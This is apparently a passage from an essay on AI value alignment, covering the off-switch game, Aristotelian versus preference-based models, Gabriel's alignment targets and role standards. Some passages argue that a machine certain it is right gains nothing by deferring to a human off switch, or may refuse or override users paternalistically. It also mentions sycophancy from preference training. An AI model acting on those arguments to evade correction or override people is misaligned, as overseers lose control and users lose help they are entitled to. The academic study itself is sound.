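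The basic game assumes that the person acts rationally. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relaxed that assumption and found a much faster way to solve such games, but they still assumed that the person knows her own reward function. In a 2024 talk, *AI*, Russell reported that an assistant of this kind could work out what a player was making in the video game Minecraft and help with it. He said that such systems were still some distance from replacing chatbots, and that people's imperfect rationality and changing preferences remained open problems.

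### When a machine should ask first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine has an incentive to let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, compared with switching the machine off, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows it. The machine's gain from letting her decide is

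$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose Ana's scheduling program is considering booking overtime. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this would leave her 10 better off than a free evening, and a 30 per cent chance that it would leave her 10 worse off. Booking at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the program asks and Ana always answers correctly, the bad cases drop out and asking is worth 7. If she answers wrongly with probability $e$, asking is worth

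$$7(1-e) - 3e = 7 - 10e,$$

which is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 0.3. With equal stakes on both sides, then, the program should ask only if Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else on board. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the child would use the switch badly. As with Ana's forced choices, a program that is certain it is right never gains by asking someone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a program that learns a person's utilities from what she tells it.

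In these calculations, Ana is wrong if her answer doesn't match her own preferences. This standard requires that her preferences have a consistent ordering and that she has some tendency to choose in line with it, but not that the ordering is justified. A different standard of error would change when the program asks her.

### Ebenezer, Sherlock and Carnegie

Sparks and Wright object to that standard. They call Russell's picture of a person the economic model, in which a rational person has stable and coherent preferences and takes the means to satisfy them. They contrast it with an Aristotelian model, in which rationality also requires good ends and the right feelings about them. They use several characters to show where the two models differ.

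Ebenezer is obsessed with money. He works tirelessly, neglects his friends and other interests, and consistently acts on his preference for money over them. A machine built on the economic model would check that he wasn't confused or misinformed, and then help him get richer. An Aristotelian machine would take his true end to be wealth in Aristotle's sense, which is the right amount of money, used in a way that leaves room for the rest of a good life.

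Sparks and Wright admit that it is odd to credit Ebenezer with an end he plainly rejects. This is false as an interpretation of what he wants, for the same reason that a list of worthwhile ends was a poor guide to what a village of spiteful people wanted. Their case is much stronger when the question is what a machine should help people do. Russell doesn't want machines so loyal that they help their owners hurt others. Sparks and Wright add that whole societies can prefer bad ends, and that slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, approved of it. A machine that measured the good only by people's preferences would have no reason to refuse to help such a society.

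Sherlock takes a drug although he judges that he shouldn't. He knows what it is doing to his life, and no irresistible craving forces him. On the economic model, the machine has to find out whether he truly prefers using or quitting. It might take him at his word and help him quit, or infer from his behaviour that he prefers using and help him come to terms with it. The Aristotelian machine would treat his judgement as his objective and his drug use as a failure of self-control.

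One repair is to model Sherlock as having preferences about his preferences. He wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it. The machine could then act on the higher-order preference and help him quit.

### Which side to correct

Sparks and Wright reply that coherence gives the machine no reason to take that side. Sherlock's two preferences conflict, and he could remove the conflict either by losing his desire for the drug or by no longer minding that he has it. Either change would make him coherent, so a machine designed only to make him coherent might just as well get him to stop minding the desire.

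They make the same point with Carnegie, who gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, even though it pains him to part with the money. He could either come to enjoy giving or stop doing it.

This argument is sound for a pair of preferences considered alone. A defender of the economic model can reply that Sherlock has other preferences too. If he loses his job, his friends and his health because of the drug, quitting removes many conflicts and accepting the habit removes only one. But after ten years all his friends may be users, and his work may be selling to them. Quitting would then conflict with nearly everything else he wants, and by the same test we should help him to use in peace.

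Always siding with the higher-order preference doesn't work either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. A machine that strengthened Huck's judgement against his sympathy would help send Jim back. The Aristotelian model can explain why Huck should follow his sympathy while Sherlock should follow his judgement, but only because it includes a view about which ends are good.

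A Humean can still treat the two cases differently. Huck's designers may care about Jim, and Sherlock's designers may want to help people live by their own considered judgements. The designers can build machines to serve these ends of their own without claiming that reason requires everyone to share them. But they can't work out how to treat each case from just Sherlock's or Huck's preferences and a demand for coherence.

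### Machines that reason about ends

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), Wright and Sparks want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. They argue that a machine taking sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. They agree with Russell that a machine should be uncertain about people's ends, but think this uncertainty plays an "ad hoc role" in his account. In their view, a machine that responded to reasons would be uncertain because it is hard to work out what is worth doing.

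The charge seems unfair to Russell. In his proposal, the machine is uncertain because its designers don't know everything people want, and it defers because people's choices are evidence of what they want. Replacing preferences with good ends would weaken the incentive to defer. Ebenezer's decisions about whether to take on more work are hardly ever wrong when judged by his own preferences, so a program uncertain about those preferences should ask him. But they are nearly always wrong when judged by what is good for him, so a program that aimed at his good should, by the same calculation, decide without him.

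### Paternalism, disagreement and feasibility

Sparks and Wright consider this loss of control themselves. They mention the reply that Ebenezer and Sherlock might be grateful afterwards if the machine really knew better. But they prefer to reply that only people can have human virtues, and that people's feelings are the main evidence about what virtue requires. For example, it takes a compassionate person to see how best to comfort someone who is grieving. A machine trying to learn what is good for people could therefore never ignore what people do and believe.

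This would keep the machine learning from people in general, but it gives Ebenezer little protection. He would be one witness among many, with no veto, and Sparks and Wright say the machine shouldn't learn what is good from people who are obviously vicious or weak-willed.

They concede that their reply doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. Ebenezer may have a right to pursue money even if he is mistaken, provided he harms no one else. Interfering with Sherlock may require his actual consent, not just the consent he would give if he were wiser. Reasonable disagreement is also a problem. John Rawls argued that questions about the good life are so difficult that sensible people will keep disagreeing about them, and that they should therefore not impose their answers on one another.

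Sparks and Wright respond that nobody wants a machine to assist with harmful ends, so it needs some conception of what is good for people. But they allow that a thin conception might be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's, on which the machine defers to people unless they would damage others' essential interests. That is sensible, but the machine would then defer to Ebenezer, who mostly harms himself, and he was the clearest case for requiring good ends as well as coherent preferences.

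Some of the worry about paternalism comes from treating a refusal to help as interference. A friend who won't help Ebenezer work through Christmas has not stopped him from doing it. But if every scheduling program refused, he might find it very hard to arrange his work, and refusal would be closer to interference.

Russell's approach can also lead to refusals. In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that people don't want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities. A well-designed machine would therefore sometimes tell a person to tie their own shoelaces, as parents do with a child. This is less paternalistic than it sounds if the person wants to stay capable. But if Ana really would rather depend on the program for everything, Russell's principle gives it no grounds to refuse her.

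The last objection is that the Aristotelian machine may be impossible to build. It needs information about how the things people choose contribute to a good life, as well as about what they choose. Sparks and Wright reply that nobody has yet developed the formal tools, and that the problem may be manageable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to existing tools for reasoning about values, including "argumentation frameworks". In these, a program records which arguments attack which others. It can accept a set of arguments if they don't attack one another and they counter every attack from outside.

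Suppose one argument is that Ana should visit her father because he is lonely, and another is that she should practise instead because her exam is tomorrow. If the school has cancelled the exam, that defeats the argument for practising, and the program can accept the argument for visiting. If the exam is going ahead and each argument attacks the other, the program can accept either but not both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think keeping both answers may help to avoid dogmatism. But Sparks and Wright wanted a machine that could determine which end to favour, and the framework doesn't do that in a conflict like this one without a further premise about which end matters more.

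Feasibility also depends on whether the machine can detect its own mistakes. If it is wrong about what Ana prefers, she will sooner or later do something it didn't predict, but her behaviour may never contradict a mistaken view of what is good for her.

### Six things a machine could aim at

There are other options besides Ebenezer's preferences and an Aristotelian account of his good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for alignment. Suppose Sherlock tells his assistant on Monday that he wants to quit drugs, and on Friday asks it to message his dealer.

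| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | His literal words | Sends the message |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by them | Sends it, with sensible wording |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows | Sends it, and next week offers before he asks |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Refuses, if being rational means acting on his own judgement |
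| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Refuses |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society defines that | Depends on how the chosen principles rank his freedom and his health |

Gabriel rejects revealed preferences as a complete target because people want things that harm them or others, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. But he is also wary of requiring ends to be rational. Someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass may be making a mistake, but philosophers disagree about whether reason can show this, and those who think it can disagree about which ends it supports. Gabriel finds much less disagreement about well-being, since most people accept that health, security, education and friendship are parts of it.

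He thinks well-being is not enough, because stealing might be in Ana's interest and she still shouldn't do it. He favours principles that combine a person's directions with limits on what the machine may do for them. He notes that, in practice, designers can align a machine only with people's beliefs about value, so they don't first have to settle whether objective values exist. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people with different moral beliefs to choose the principles. A Humean could help choose them without conceding anything about reason and ends.

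### What people would want if they knew more

Informed preferences look like a good compromise, because they let a machine correct people without bringing in anyone else's ends. Peter Railton gave a careful version in "Moral Realism" (1986). In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse while clear fluids would help. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want the actual Lonnie to want. The informed version serves as an adviser rather than a model to copy, since the two may need different things. An Ana who already knew every train time would have no use for a timetable, but she would want the real Ana to check it.

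In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a similar idea in economics. Many behavioural economists treat people's choices as true preferences distorted by errors, and recommend policies that would satisfy the true preferences. Infante and colleagues object that these economists have invented a perfectly rational agent inside the person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists haven't found any such agent, and the economists haven't explained how its preferences would form.

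They illustrate this with a man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose he had perfect attention, memory and powers of reasoning. He would know exactly how each would taste and affect his health, but he might still feel more drawn to whichever was in front. He isn't making an error of fact or logic, so removing such errors wouldn't necessarily reveal a stable preference.

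The objection also applies to inferring biases along with goals. Separating a reward function from a planner treats a person as having consistent wants and making mistakes in pursuing them. If an observer decides that someone who keeps eating donuts really prefers the vegetarian café, Infante and colleagues can ask what makes that preference the true one. It would be reasonable to answer that the person regrets the donuts and takes detours to avoid the shop, but there may be no answer if what he wants just changes depending on how far he is from the shop.

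Idealising preferences still works well when a preference depends on a false belief, as Lonnie's craving does. Nobody has to assume an inner Lonnie, because a doctor can tell Lonnie he is dehydrated and see what he then asks for. Ana's program can likewise tell her that the school has cancelled her exam. Even Hume allowed that reason can correct mistakes of this kind. But for choices like the one in the cafeteria, the informed adviser may have no preference to report. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities and let them choose, but Ana's program still has to list one activity first.

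Better information doesn't help with Ebenezer either because, as Gabriel points out, Hume thought a well-informed person could have any end. It also gives us no basis for choosing between a person's old and new preferences when their values change without their becoming better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note can happen.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards appropriate to its role, rather than satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When raters compare two answers from a language model, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

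For a general assistant, the standard would be an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It gives a person's values more weight than a passing request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people, so it may try to dissuade someone acting in anger and may refuse to help cause harm.

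On this view, Ana's program would tell her about the cancelled exam but wouldn't rank her music against her father. Sherlock's assistant could remind him on Friday of what he said on Monday. Ebenezer's might mention that he has turned down every invitation this year, and then do his accounts. The program that serves the woman who frightens her father could predict that she will want to visit him but still decline to book the visit, because no standard he had agreed to would allow it. None of these programs needs a rational ranking of final ends.

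Whether the standards themselves require such a ranking depends on what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two possibilities. The first is that it may be enough for everyone to gain compared with a fair starting point. Hume could have accepted that, since he thought rules of property arose much as two men come to row a boat together without promising to. The second, which they seem to favour, is that standards must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding which rejections are reasonable means judging some people's reasons to be better than others'. That is a modest step towards a justified ordering, though it concerns what people may demand of one another and still lets Ana decide how to spend her evenings.

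People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that they would hypothetically accept, and letting people run separate systems where the effects on others are small. The first suggestion has the same problem as overruling Sherlock on the grounds that a wiser Sherlock would have consented. The second is more convincing, and would cover most of what a scheduling program does.

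Recent papers have mostly adopted the proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the argument that preferences are only proxies for values, norms and reasons. *Positive Alignment* (2026) concludes that role standards may sometimes override what people prefer, to better support their relationships and institutions. That brings back some paternalism, but people can at least read and dispute a published standard, which they can't do with a machine's private theory of what is good for them.

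*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws. It cites evidence that training on human preferences often makes models sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. This is a good reason not to treat users' approval as proof that the help was good. But distinguishing aspirations from flaws raises the problem of Sherlock and Huck again, since the judgement a person aspires to live by can itself be the flaw.

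Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, supports role standards but shows that they can be hard to identify even within one workplace. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled preferences could miss the difference. Li also warns that negotiation takes effort and resources. Groups have to organise, work out what they value and make themselves heard, and those with the fewest resources for this could end up with standards that other people wrote.
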